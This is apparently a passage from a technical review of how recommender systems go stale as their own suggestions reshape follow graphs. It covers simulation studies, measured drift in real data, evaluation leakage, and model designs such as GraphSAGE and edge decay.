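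The feedback loop can also hide staleness. Suppose the baker in Maya's suggestions has an organic rate of 4% and the goalkeeper 2%, the recommender adds half of each account's predicted rate to its organic rate, and the model has settled on predictions of 8% and 4%. A World Cup then changes the organic rates to 3% for the baker and 4% for the goalkeeper. The old model still shows the baker more, so the actual rates are 3% + 4% = 7% for the baker and 4% + 2% = 6% for the goalkeeper. The baker still ranks first in the new data, so a test that checks only ranking does not detect the problem. Retraining once gives predictions of 7% and 6%, in the same wrong order. Those predictions lead to actual rates of 6.5% and 7%, so only the second retraining puts the goalkeeper first.

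Tests on existing users can mislead in a similar way if people outside the test respond differently. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well findings about an app's current users carry over to potential users when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the current users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite.

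Engineers can detect the loop by adding a little random noise to the predictions and checking whether it affects later ones. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues piloted this on a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). They give the example of a model that labels a search result as news partly because many people click on it. The search engine then features the result, which brings more clicks and raises the model's estimated probability that it is news. In the follow-rate example, engineers could raise the predictions for randomly chosen accounts by one percentage point. If b is 0.5, the next model's predictions for those accounts will be half a point higher on average than without the change. Because the noise is random, only the recommender's own influence can explain the difference. But if the noise is small compared with the normal variation in follow rates, engineers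 need data on many accounts to measure b precisely.

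## A simulated platform where the recommender reshapes its own training graph

The simulations described so far show how recommendations change a network, but not how much that change harms the recommender. In December 2025, Koley and Digrajkar measured this harm on a simulated platform where a recommender's own recommendations keep changing the follow graph it learns from. They compared the recommender's accuracy with and without retraining.

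### How the simulator works

The main experiments simulate 100 users, called agents, that follow fixed rules. Each agent's interests are a list of 30 numbers, one for each topic. Some agents are enthusiasts, who post often, and the rest are casual users, who post little. A run lasts 50 steps, each representing roughly a day.

In each step, agents publish posts, and a graph attention network chooses which posts other agents see. Agents react to some of these posts and may follow the agents who wrote them. The simulator adds the new follows to the graph and, every five steps, retrains the network on the updated graph. The recommender never suggests accounts, so it influences follows only through the posts it shows.

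The probability that an agent follows another is

σ(−1 + 2 × similarity + engagement)

Similarity measures how well the two agents' interests match, and engagement reflects whether the agent responded to the other's content. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If both terms run from 0 to 1, the rule gives these results:

| Similarity | Engagement | Sum | Probability of a follow |
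|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The recommender affects this rule by determining whether a user sees someone's posts and which ones. Suppose Maya and the baker have a similarity of 0.5. If the feed never shows Maya the baker's posts, she has no occasion to follow him. If it shows her a post that she ignores, the probability that she follows him is 0.50. If she likes the post, the sum is 1 and the probability rises to 0.73.

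These probabilities are far higher than anything measured on a real platform. Two agents with nothing in common still connect 27% of the time, whereas the health advertisements on X gained three followers from 14,471 views. Koley and Digrajkar nevertheless report a sparse graph, with a density of about 0.025, or about 124 ties among 100 agents by their formula. Because agents have only two or three ties each, this graph probably goes out of date faster than one in which people have hundreds.

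### What the recommender loses without retraining

The recommender had a validation AUC of 0.85 when it was retrained every five steps. Without retraining, its AUC had fallen to 0.71 by step 50. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the frozen model lost 40% of its advantage over chance.

Koley and Digrajkar also tested a simpler recommender that doesn't use the graph. It ranks posts by how closely their topics match the user's interests, and it had an AUC of 0.79. If the figures are comparable, the retrained graph model scores 0.06 higher than this recommender and the frozen one scores 0.08 lower. A platform that can't retrain its graph model might then do better with the simpler method.

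The 0.79 and the 0.85 may not be comparable, though, because each recommender in a closed loop creates its own test data. It chooses which posts users see and influences whom they follow, so the two scores may describe somewhat different networks. The simulator also has access to each agent's true interests and can match posts to them directly. A real platform has to infer interests from behaviour, and those estimates go out of date too, so a real similarity ranker would probably score lower than 0.79 and lose accuracy over time.

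The AUC measures how well the model predicts interactions with posts, such as likes, but not how well it predicts follows. Accuracy on the two could decline at different speeds, because an agent who likes baking posts this week will probably like them next week but can follow a given baker only once.

The paper gives no confidence interval for either AUC, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain in another set of runs. It also gives no decay curve to show when the loss occurred, and Koley and Digrajkar tested only one retraining interval, five steps. If the AUC fell evenly over 50 steps, the model would lose only 0.014 between retrainings, and without retraining it would take about 21 steps to drop below the similarity ranker. Retraining every ten steps might then be almost as good as every five. If most of the loss came in the first few steps, even five steps would be too long to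 wait.

It is also unclear from the figures how much of the loss the recommender caused. Agents would have followed one another without any recommendations, and that alone would have made the frozen model less accurate. To separate the two causes, the researchers could have tested the frozen model on two runs with the same random seed, one with recommendations and one without. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.80 without recommendations and to 0.71 with them. Then 0.05 of the loss would come from changes that would have happened anyway, and the other 0.09 would be recommendation-induced drift.

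They did compare the networks themselves in this way, and found that recommendations made the graph denser and more clustered. The gap was about twice as large late in a run as early on. This shows that the recommender changes its own training data, but it doesn't measure how much that particular change harms the recommender's predictions.

Newer simulators have some of the missing controls. Perez and colleagues simulate 300 users and can either update the link-prediction model periodically or train it only once. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) has adjustable settings for the retraining interval and for how often users accept recommendations instead of choosing for themselves. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) simulates users with language models and retrains the recommender after every cycle. However, these projects mainly study segregation and the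 variety of what people consume, and the last two simulate users choosing items, not following one another.

### When recommendations begin

Most of the paper is instead about whether it matters when a new platform switches on its recommender. Koley and Digrajkar started recommendations at step 10, 25 or 40 and measured the network at the end, mainly by its transitivity, the share of two-step connections that close into a triangle.

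Transitivity was 0.27 when recommendations started at step 10 and 0.24 when they started at step 40, a drop of about 10%. The later start also made content 9% more diverse and reduced modularity, a measure of how sharply the network divides into communities, by 4%. Engagement differed by less than 8%.

The paper's abstract and conclusion reverse this result. According to both, starting at step 10 decreases transitivity, although the conclusion gives the same two figures, "from 0.27 to 0.24". According to the results and the explanation in the body, starting late lowers it.

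According to that explanation, early recommendations show agents posts that match their interests before they have made any connections, so they mostly meet similar agents. Agents that get no recommendations for the first 25 steps form some ties between communities, and those ties persist after the recommender starts. Using runs with identical random seeds, the researchers attributed 58% of the timing effect to this early structure, 27% to the greater variety of content when recommendations began, and 15% to the late starters having had fewer recommendations.

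That last share may be too low. By step 50, a network that started at step 10 had received recommendations for 40 steps, and one that started at step 40 for only 10. The effect of recommendations grows during a run, so it had less time to build up in the networks that started late. Koley and Digrajkar also found that their networks don't settle until about step 80. The comparison would be fairer if each network were measured 40 steps after its own start, or if all of them ran until they settled.

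The similarity ranker produced nearly the same timing effect, 9% against 10%. It never uses the graph, so a change in who follows whom can't alter its scores. Most of the timing effect therefore needs only the first half of the loop, in which recommendations change the network. The two AUC figures are the evidence for the second half, in which the changed network affects the recommender.

The effect also shrinks as the network grows:

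| Agents | Drop in transitivity from starting late |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 5%, not statistically significant |

The researchers could afford only three runs at the largest size, and chance could explain the result (p = 0.12). They suggest that the effect may level off at around 5% on real platforms, but their figures don't support this. The effect fell by two percentage points between 100 and 1,000 agents and by three more between 1,000 and 10,000. If it kept falling by three points with each tenfold increase, it would vanish before the network reached half a million users. It also fell from 10% to 7% in a preliminary test that gave agents a realistic spread of posting rates in place of the two fixed types.

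Koley and Digrajkar tentatively advise new platforms to begin with a chronological feed and add recommendations after three or four weeks. They recommend testing this in an experiment first. The advice is of little use to a platform like Instagram, whose users formed their networks years ago.

### Whether the loop settles

Each round of recommendations could also push a simulated platform further from where it began. To check, the researchers calculated what happens to a small disturbance near the point where the averages of user satisfaction, density and clustering all stay constant. Under the default settings, each step multiplies the disturbance by at most 0.87, so at most about half of it is left after five steps.

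The result depends on how strongly agents react to bad recommendations. By default, a poor match lowers satisfaction 1.2 times as much as a good match raises it. When this ratio exceeds 1.8, the multiplier rises to 1.12 and disturbances grow. In those runs, average satisfaction fell to about 0.1 by step 100.

This kind of stability differs from performative stability, in which retraining no longer changes the model. The three averages could stay constant while individual follows kept changing and the model's weights changed with them. A frozen model could therefore go stale even on a platform that looked steady.

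### How the simulator was matched to Mastodon and Bluesky

Koley and Digrajkar tuned their parameters until the simulator reproduced figures for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and then compared it with Bluesky. They say the Mastodon match shows only that the tuning worked, and they present Bluesky as the real test because they set the parameters before looking at its figures. Simulated networks of 500 users came within about 3% to 6% of Bluesky on measures such as clustering and the share of follows that are mutual.

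The Mastodon data come from *Follow the “Mastodon”* (Zignani, Gaito and Rossi, 2018), which maps about 479,000 users and 5.6 million follows. Mastodon had no recommendation algorithms at the time, so the data are a good record of how people connect on their own, but they can't be used to test whether the simulator gets the effect of recommendations right. The dataset contains follows and information about each server, such as its topics and total number of posts, but not individual users' posts. Yet Koley and Digrajkar list Mastodon figures for user retention and engagement, and describe basing their agents' posting rates and interests on real data. These must have come from another source. If they came from Bluesky, Bluesky wasn't an independent test.

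The dataset cited for the Bluesky comparison doesn't cover the whole study period. Koley and Digrajkar report calibrating on data from January to June 2024 and testing on July to December, with errors of 9% to 15%. The dataset they cite, described in *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (Failla and Rossetti, 2024), contains posts only up to 18 March 2024. Its follows have no dates, so they can't show how the follow graph grew. Koley and Digrajkar could have collected more of Bluesky's public data themselves, but they name no other source.

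The researchers say in one place that they picked 500 Bluesky users at random, and in another that they collected them by moving outwards from user to user. Only the second method could work. Failla and Rossetti counted about 4.1 million users and 145 million follows, so 500 randomly chosen users would have about two follow links among themselves, too few to measure clustering.

Even a perfect match on these measures wouldn't support the AUC figures. Clustering and mutual follows describe the shape of the network, and a simulator could reproduce that shape while its recommender went stale much faster or slower than a real one. No one has checked the drop from 0.85 to 0.71 against a real platform's logs.

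### Figures and references that don't add up

Several numbers in the paper contradict one another. Koley and Digrajkar give Mastodon's clustering coefficient as 0.23 in their calibration results and as 0.65 to 0.71 in their analysis of scale. Zignani and colleagues found averages between 0.08 and 0.35 on four of the largest servers, which fits only the 0.23 figure. Koley and Digrajkar also give the path length, the typical number of steps between two users, as 3.7 in one place and 12.3 in the other. Different samples of users might explain some of these differences.

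The researchers fitted the formula 0.82 × n^(−0.08) to predict clustering in a network of n users. They report that it gives 0.68 for 10,000 users and cite this as evidence that the simulator agrees with Mastodon, but the formula actually gives 0.39. They also count 18 combinations of settings, but three start times, three mixes of users and three exploration rates would make 27.

One of the labels also appears to be reversed. The researchers define the exploration rate so that a lower rate makes agents explore more widely. In the results, however, they call the lowest rate "low exploration" and present its slightly more diverse content as surprising, though their definition would lead one to expect it.

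The references have similar problems. Koley and Digrajkar cite *Recommender Systems with Social Regularization* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) for their point about concept drift, but the paper doesn't discuss it. Ma and colleagues predicted ratings of films and other products by pulling each user's embedding towards those of their friends, which cut prediction errors by roughly 3% to 7% compared with a similar method that ignored friends. They kept the friend network fixed and hid ratings at random rather than by date, so the experiment couldn't have detected drift. The citation therefore doesn't support the idea that a model can go stale as its graph changes, though the idea doesn't depend on it.

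Koley and Digrajkar also wrongly describe *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) as a Reddit study. It reports an experiment on Spotify that randomly gave some of about 850,000 subscribers personalised podcast suggestions and the rest a list of popular podcasts. Personalised suggestions raised podcast listening by 29%, and the people who listened chose a narrower range of topics. Koley and Digrajkar's reference list names the wrong authors for this paper, apart from Holtz. For Twitter's algorithmic timeline of 2016, they cite *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020), which is about music.

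The AUC figures are better used to illustrate how staleness could work than to estimate its size. Wrong references don't change what a simulation computes, and the figures may be exactly what the program produced, but readers have to take them on trust, and the errors elsewhere make that harder. Rerunning the code would help. According to the abstract, the configuration files and scripts are being released, but a later passage makes release of the full set conditional on a publisher accepting the paper. With the code, other researchers could record the frozen model's AUC at every step and repeat the test with recommendations switched off.

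## Drift measured in real recommendation data

Koley and Digrajkar's simulated recommender fell from an AUC of 0.85 to 0.71 without retraining, but real models do not all decay steadily. Some data go out of date within hours and some stay useful for months, and common test methods can hide the difference. *Test-time GNN Model Evaluation on Dynamic Graphs* (2025) links longer gaps between training and use to larger shifts in the data. *ATLAS* (2026) notes that companies commonly retrain very large GNNs daily or weekly to keep up with drift.

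### When old data mislead

Verachtert, Michiels and Goethals (2022), in *Are We Forgetting Something?*, tested whether recommenders perform better when trained without older data. They used page views from two news sites and three online shops. On each dataset they trained up to seven recommenders twice, once on all the data before a cut-off time and once on only the most recent part of it. They chose the length of the recent part using an earlier test period, so the final test data didn't influence the choice.

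Each model then had to predict the last item each user viewed after the cut-off. The score, NDCG@10, depends on where that item ranks in the model's top ten. It is 100% for first place, 50% for third and 0% if the item is missing. The table gives the results for item-kNN, a standard method that recommends items whose audiences overlap with those of items the user has already viewed.

| Dataset | Period covered | Best window | Score with all data | Score with best window |
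|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 7 days | 2 hours | 1.27% | 4.91% |
| Adressa (news) | 7 days | 5 hours | 0.44% | 5.40% |
| Yoochoose (shop) | 182 days | 10 days | 16.50% | 17.84% |
| RETAIL (shop) | 98 days | 37 days | 6.42% | 6.43% |
| CosmeticsShop | 152 days | 99 days | 4.89% | 4.90% |

On the news sites, most of the week's data made recommendations worse. An article that drew 50,000 views on Monday can outrank one that drew 5,000 in the past hour, although hardly anyone still wants to read the older article. The effect was largest for a simple list of the most viewed articles, whose score on Adressa rose from 0.37% to 12.57% when it counted only the last hour.

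Forgetting old data helped much less on the shop datasets. It improved Item-kNN by 8% on Yoochoose and hardly at all on the other two. CosmeticsShop changed so little over time that most methods did best using nearly all the data.

The choice of window also changed which method scored best. Trained on all the data, the neural network GRU4Rec came first on both news datasets. With tuned windows it came last on both, because the simpler methods improved so much and its own score fell. Verachtert and colleagues suspect they couldn't tune GRU4Rec properly because it trains too slowly.

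They also ran two live trials on news sites, using lists of popular articles. In one, a list based on the past hour got 7% more clicks than one based on the past three hours. In the other, a two-hour window beat both a six-hour and a ten-hour window by 7% to 8%. The six-hour and ten-hour lists did about equally well.

These results show that old data can mislead a model, but they don't show how fast a model goes stale, because every model in the offline tests had data up to the start of the test period. The researchers varied only how much older data to add. They tested only one period per dataset and did not test a social network. Accounts usually stay relevant for much longer than news articles, so follow data may behave more like the shop data, but that is a guess.

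### Shifts that stay within bounds

Zhu, Fu and colleagues, several of whom work at the online marketplace Shopee, studied how the inputs of a working recommender change from day to day (*ELBO_TDS*, 2025). Their main dataset covers 40 days of an e-commerce search system with 206 features, including numbers such as an item's recent click-through rate, lists of a user's past purchases, and categories.

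To measure how much individual numbers varied, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If an item's click-through rate is 1%, 2% and 3% on three days, the mean is 2%, the standard deviation is about 0.8 percentage points and the coefficient is about 0.4. To compare whole distributions on different days, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

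All the features fluctuated, some far more than others. For most users and items, however, the fluctuations stayed within bounds, and the divergence between days accumulated little over time. The researchers therefore propose that, within a "manageable time window", user preferences and item characteristics have a stable core with short-term fluctuations around it.

The right response to staleness depends on whether the drift accumulates. Suppose a feature is 10 on the day of training, 12 the next day, 9 the day after that and 11 a month later. A model loses some accuracy as soon as it goes into use, but it is hardly worse after a month than after a day. If the feature instead rose by one every day, the model would keep getting worse until someone retrained it.

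The evidence for bounded drift is weaker than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues call an item's click-through rate stable if its coefficient of variation is below 4, which allows a standard deviation of nearly four times the mean. For n non-negative values, the coefficient can't exceed √n, so every item would pass with 16 or fewer daily values. Elsewhere in the paper, they also describe category distributions as drifting continuously.

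Most of these features are also inputs, so they describe p(U, I), the mix of users and items, more than p(R | U, I), the way users respond. Click-through rates are a partial exception because they record responses. Concept drift could go undetected if the mix of inputs stays steady.

Zhu and colleagues built a training method around their hypothesis. For each training record, it makes up to four altered copies that imitate ordinary fluctuations. It nudges numbers up or down a little, hides parts of the purchase history and drops some categories. The model then learns by minimising

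prediction loss + α × (reconstruction loss + prior loss)

The prior loss pulls the embeddings of all the copies towards their average, so the model learns to ignore the fluctuations. On its own, this could discard too much detail and give all cooking fans the same embedding. The reconstruction loss prevents this by requiring the embedding to keep enough detail to rebuild the original features. The number α sets the weight of these two terms.

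In a two-week live test on the search system, the method raised sales per user by 2.33%. During the test, a big promotion abruptly changed shoppers' behaviour. The ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply at the start of the promotion, even though the platform kept retraining the model on new data. The new method's accuracy fell less and recovered faster. The drop was too sudden to be steady decay or gentle fluctuation, and recent data from ordinary days couldn't have prepared the model for it.

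One of the tests does involve follows. It uses KuaiRand-1K, a public dataset of 1,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou that records whether a user followed a video's creator. The new method raised the AUC for predicting follows from 0.782 to 0.826. But the AUC calculated separately for each user and then averaged was 0.502 with both methods, barely better than guessing. The models could predict which users were likely to follow someone, or which creators were likely to gain followers, but not which creators a particular user would follow. Only about 0.1% of the records are follows, so the test period contains roughly 700 of them.

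### No uniform decline over the years

In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Scheidt and Beel (2021) went through ten datasets of ratings from MovieLens, Netflix, Amazon and Yelp in chronological order, most of them year by year. At each step they retrained six recommenders from scratch on all the data so far and measured their accuracy.

Accuracy changed over time on nine of the ten datasets, sometimes for the better. On Netflix data, prediction errors shrank from 1.09–1.24 rating points to 0.86–0.93. On Amazon's toys, the ranking score fell from 0.02–0.09 to at most 0.01. On the largest MovieLens dataset, errors grew for five years and then shrank again. The accuracy of different methods usually rose and fell together, which suggests that the changes came mainly from the data.

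Scheidt and Beel retrained every model at every step, so a fall in accuracy in their results isn't caused by staleness. On a growing shopping site, for instance, the task gets harder because there are more products to choose from. An engineer who saw a frozen model's accuracy fall by the same amount might wrongly blame the model's age.

Most studies couldn't reveal such trends. Scheidt and Beel found that of the 55 papers at a leading 2020 conference that evaluated algorithms, 89% gave only a single score for the whole period. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes a test that retrains models over time and measures how well they retain old patterns and how quickly they adapt to new ones.

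### How a test can hide drift

A test can also hide drift if some of the training data are from later than the test data. Suppose 2% of users who see a goalkeeper's account follow him in the first half of the year, and 6% do in the second half because of a World Cup. If engineers pick their test data at random from the whole year, the model learns a rate of 4% and the test data also show 4%, so the model looks well calibrated. If they train on the first half and test on the second, they detect the drift, because the model predicts 2% and the actual rate is 6%.

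Many researchers use a leave-one-out split, which hides each user's last action and trains on the rest. The training data leaves out anything a user did after the hidden action, but it still includes what other users did later. Suppose Ana made her last follow in 2015. Ben followed many of the same accounts as Ana before then, and many of the same accounts as Elif in 2018. A model trained on all these follows learns that Ana resembles Ben and Ben resembles Elif, so when it is tested on Ana's 2015 follow, it may suggest an account that didn't exist until 2018.

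In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021) took ten years of data from each of four sources, tested on users whose last action fell in the fifth year, and added later years to the training data one at a time. All four models they tried recommended items that didn't exist yet at the time of the test. With two extra years of Yelp reviews, such items made up about 5% of the recommendations from one model, SASRec.

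The extra data could raise or lower accuracy. The share of test cases in which the right item appeared among the top 20 changed by −38% to +66%, depending on the model and dataset. For LightGCN, the one GNN in the study, it changed by −10% to +23%. Future data help by revealing trends that the model couldn't have known about, but they also lead it to fill some of the top 20 places with items that can't be right. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct the results of a leaky test.

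Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, examined 88 papers from the 2020 to 2022 editions of the main recommender conference and found that 59% used random or leave-one-out splits. Only four used a sliding window, which repeats the test on successive time periods and so could show whether a model's accuracy changes.

The usual remedy is to train on all data before a fixed date and test on later data. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes this as the closest match to real use. *Time to Split* (2025) compared different splits for models that predict a user's next action and found that the choice of split can change which model ranks first.

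### A network from the future

The follow graph can leak future information into training even if the rest of the data is split by time. *Collaborative Topic Regression with Social Matrix Factorization for Recommendation Systems* (Purushotham, Liu and Kuo, 2012) was among the first papers to point this out. Its model predicted which web pages people would bookmark on the site Delicious, using past bookmarks, the content of the pages and the users' social network. The data covered 1,867 users with about 15,000 ties between them.

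The researchers had used the final version of the network throughout, as if its ties had always existed. But people may connect because they discover that they like the same things, so a tie formed in June may partly reflect what someone bookmarked in May. To test this, the researchers compared the final network with the network at the time of each training set. The model's recall, the share of a user's bookmarks that it found, was 3% to 5% higher with the final network. This leak of later information was larger when there was less training data.

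This effect is large compared with the benefit the paper reports from using the network. In tests that used the final network, the model beat a similar one without social ties by 2.5% to 3%, so the leak might account for much or all of that benefit on Delicious.

On platforms with recommendations, the feedback loop could cause the same leak. If Maya likes a recommended football clip and then follows the player, the like led to the follow. A model that uses the follow to predict the like will look very accurate in a test but lose that advantage in real use, when the follow hasn't happened yet.

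VK's engineers found that training on a graph with later friendships lowered their model's AUC, the opposite of the Delicious result. The results probably differ because the Delicious model could use the future ties when it was scored, while VK's model apparently had to predict without them.

### How quickly old follows lose value

The best recent evidence on follow graphs comes from *Revisiting Temporal Link Prediction through Structural Proximity* (Fei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses personalised PageRank to predict future links. This method runs a random walk that starts at a user and has a fixed chance of jumping back there at each step, and it gives high scores to the accounts the walk reaches often. It resembles the walks behind Who to Follow and has no trained weights.

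Fei and colleagues compared three ways of treating old edges. They could count all edges equally, ignore edges older than a cut-off, or let each edge's weight fade with age according to

weight = 2^(−age / h)

where h is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, a follow made 60 days ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right account among the candidates, so first place gives 1 and fourth place gives 0.25. The table shows it multiplied by 100 for two follow graphs and, for contrast, UCI, a network of messages between students.

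| Network | All edges equal | Recent edges only | Fading weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (follows) | 72.1 | 71.2 | 75.6 |
| Flickr (follows) | 70.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| UCI (messages) | 51.4 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Fading weights improved predictions by about 5% on both follow graphs and by 41% on the message network. Old follows lose some of their value, but far less than old messages do. Deleting old follows brought no clear benefit, probably because they still provide paths to accounts the user might follow next.

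On the test data, this simple method also beat every trained model in Fei and colleagues' comparison on both follow graphs, by 20% on YouTube and 15% on Flickr. It has no weights that can become outdated, and it used an up-to-date graph for every prediction, but its lead doesn't prove that old weights held the trained models back. Fei and colleagues traced about half of the gap on YouTube to cases in which counting the paths between two users was enough to identify the right account, and the best trained model made poor use of that information.

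Trained models may also ignore an edge's age when they should use it. *What Do Temporal Graph Learning Models Learn?* (2025) found that the models it tested gave an edge much the same score no matter how long ago it last appeared. Simple rules that favour recently active accounts often do about as well as the best of these models.

How much staleness such tests can detect depends on what the model may update during the test. *Temporal Graph Benchmark for Machine Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2023), a widely used collection of test datasets, distinguishes three settings:

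| Setting | Record of recent edges | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | Frozen | Frozen |
| Streaming | Updated | Frozen |
| Live-update | Updated | Updated |

*UTG* (2024) explains that in the deployed setting, the embeddings from the last training snapshot are used for the whole test period. Maya's football follow would never reach the model. In the streaming setting it would, but the weights W would not change. The gap between the first two settings therefore measures how much performance drops because of an outdated graph and outdated embeddings, and the gap between the last two measures the drop from old weights. The benchmark uses the streaming setting, so its scores don't include the performance a platform loses by working from an old snapshot.

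Companies judge that loss differently. According to *LiGNN* (2024), LinkedIn recomputes embeddings in near real time after a member clicks, connects or applies for a job, to avoid stale recommendations. VK, whose model suggests friends rather than posts, updates only on a schedule. The two choices are compatible, since LinkedIn cares most about freshness when members interact with posts, but neither measures how much accuracy is lost.

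Two other studies did find that models performed markedly worse when graph data shifted over time. *Attention Dispersion in Dynamic Graph Transformers* (2026) found that larger shifts went with larger drops in performance, and that the same datasets were hard for several models. *When Can You Correct Distribution Drift in Temporal Graph Generation?* (2026) trained a model to generate the next stage of an evolving network. As training went on, its loss on the training period improved by a factor of 7.8, while its loss on the following period rose by a factor of 3.4, because the model was learning details that didn't last. The factor of 3.4 is weak evidence of how much a recommender's ranking would suffer, since the model generates whole graphs and doesn't recommend accounts, and a loss can grow very quickly when a model is confidently wrong.

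Neither the follow-graph scores nor the benchmark's settings show how accuracy changes with time since training. Fei and colleagues report one average for each test period, which could reflect a slow decline, a sudden drop or no change within that period. The section on retraining covers a more direct test, comparing update schedules.

### How much of the drift the recommender causes

None of these studies measured how much of the drift in a live follow graph the recommender caused, and their data mix all the causes together. Verachtert and colleagues took two of their datasets from sites with live recommenders, so some of the clicks were probably responses to recommendations. A list of popular articles on a homepage brings those articles more clicks, which can keep them on the list for the next hour. Part of the advantage of very recent data might come from this loop rather than from readers'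 changing interests.

Zhu and colleagues group changes in exposure with promotions and trends. Their method tries to make the model robust to all of these at once, without needing to know how much each one contributes. The YouTube and Flickr data date from the 2000s, long before feeds filled with recommended posts, and they record who followed whom but not which follows came from a suggestion.

The closest measurement of the recommender's contribution comes from VK, where Utushkin and colleagues tested a new model against the previous system on live traffic for two weeks. Friendships formed through recommendations rose by 16%, and the number of people who added a recommended friend rose by 11.5%. Users also spent 0.28% more time in the content feed, which the engineers attribute to users having more friends and therefore more to see. Changing the model thus changed the graph that the next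 model would learn from.

The test doesn't show how many of the extra friendships would have formed anyway, or whether they made the old model's predictions worse. VK could study the effect on predictions with data it already has, since its graph stores the date of every friendship and its logs record every suggestion. Engineers could freeze a model and track its accuracy separately for users who receive many suggestions and users who receive few. The groups would differ in other ways, so the result would be suggestive at best unless VK assigned people to them at random.

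## Model designs that keep up with a changing graph

VK's engineers can't retrain their friend recommender each time someone adds a friend, because a training run takes more than two days. Some researchers deal with this by building models that can use new follows without changing their weights. Others look for ways to update the weights with less computation.

### Computing embeddings from current neighbours

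Methods such as DeepWalk, which learn a separate embedding for each user, have no embedding for a new user until the next training run, and that run may change everyone else's embeddings. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) explains that many of these methods have a training objective that stays the same if all the embeddings are rotated or reflected together. For example, swapping the cooking and football coordinates in every embedding would leave all the dot products unchanged, so a new run could produce either version.

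GraphSAGE, the model they proposed, learns a rule for computing embeddings. This makes it an inductive encoder, meaning that it can embed users who were absent from the training data. Each user starts with a list of features, such as profile details, and each layer of the network then goes through the same steps:

1. Sample a fixed number of the user's neighbours and combine their embeddings, for example by averaging them.
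2. Join the result to the user's own embedding, multiply by the learned weights W and apply σ.
3. Scale the new embedding so that its length is 1.

Suppose Nina joins a platform after a model is trained and picks topics that give her the features (0.2, 0.4). She follows two accounts at (0.8, 0.0) and (0.4, 0.4), which average (0.6, 0.2). If the learned weights count her own features and her neighbours' average equally, the result is (0.4, 0.3), which scales to (0.8, 0.6) at length 1. She then follows a third account at (0.0, 0.8). Her neighbours' average becomes (0.4, 0.4), and the combined result becomes (0.3, 0.4), which scales to (0.6, 0.8). The baker's score falls from 0.78 to 0.62 and the goalkeeper's rises from 0.62 to 0.78, although the weights haven't changed.

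The rule needs informative features, and VK's basic ones did little better than guessing. A version using only embeddings learned from user IDs reached an AUC of 0.600, close to the full model's 0.628, so most of the accuracy comes from values the model learned for people present at training. Utushkin and colleagues list inductive encoding of newcomers' first few friendships as one possible way to serve these users between training runs.

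Snapchat computes GNN embeddings for its recently active users every day. Before it adopted these embeddings, it found candidates for friend suggestions mainly by searching friends of friends. According to *GiGL* (2025), the company's account of its graph-learning system, launching GraphSAGE embeddings improved three business metrics by 10%, 11.6% and 7%. The paper lists new friends made and savings in computing costs as examples of such metrics, but doesn't specify which metric each figure refers to. Replacing GraphSAGE with a graph attention network later brought gains of 6.5% and 2.9%. The engineers suspect that attention helps because some friends are more informative than others.

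Even when the model's weights are fixed, the platform has to run the encoder over the graph again to get fresh embeddings. Snapchat's full pipeline, including training, takes over 11 hours on a graph of about 900 million users and 16.8 billion ties. *ATLAS* is a system for running the inference step on a single machine.

### Giving recent follows more weight

A plain average treats a follow from ten years ago like one from yesterday. Edge decay multiplies each edge by

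weight = exp(−λ × age)

where λ sets how fast old edges fade. This is the half-life formula that Fei and colleagues tested, written differently. A half-life of 30 days corresponds to λ = ln 2 / 30, or about 0.023 per day.

Suppose Maya followed her three cooking accounts 60 days ago and the football account today. Each cooking account has a weight of 0.25 and the football account has a weight of 1.

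| | Maya's embedding | Baker's score | Goalkeeper's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average with decay | (0.34, 0.66) | 0.37 | 0.63 |

With decay, Maya's one tap on a suggestion outweighs three older choices. This helps if her interests have changed, but it does harm if she followed the footballer on a whim.

Exponential decay takes little compute because it shrinks all old edges by the same factor. A platform can store one running total and multiply it by exp(−λ × time since the last update) whenever it reads the total or adds an edge. For the same reason, decay doesn't capture a loss of interest when a user is inactive. If Maya stays away for a year, all four weights shrink equally and her average stays the same.

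*Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that narrows tens of thousands of posts from a member's network to the few hundred that LinkedIn's main ranking model scores. One of its inputs records how the viewer has engaged with each author, broken down by type of action (such as likes, comments and follows) and by period (such as the last hour, day and week). The system learns how much each combination of action and period matters, so clicks and follows can lose influence at different rates, and LinkedIn doesn't have to choose a single rate of decay.

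When the engineers removed all the features that describe the relationship between viewer and author, the smaller model's recall fell by 7.9%, compared with 3.1% when they removed the features that describe a post's content. Recall here means the share of the main ranking model's top ten posts that the smaller model also places in its top ten. The larger drop may partly reflect how heavily the main model relies on these relationships, and the test doesn't isolate the value of recent actions.

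### Keeping only recent interactions

A sliding window gives edges inside it full weight and drops the rest. If Maya's window covered only the last 30 days, her embedding would equal the football account's, (0.0, 1.0), and would no longer reflect her interest in cooking.

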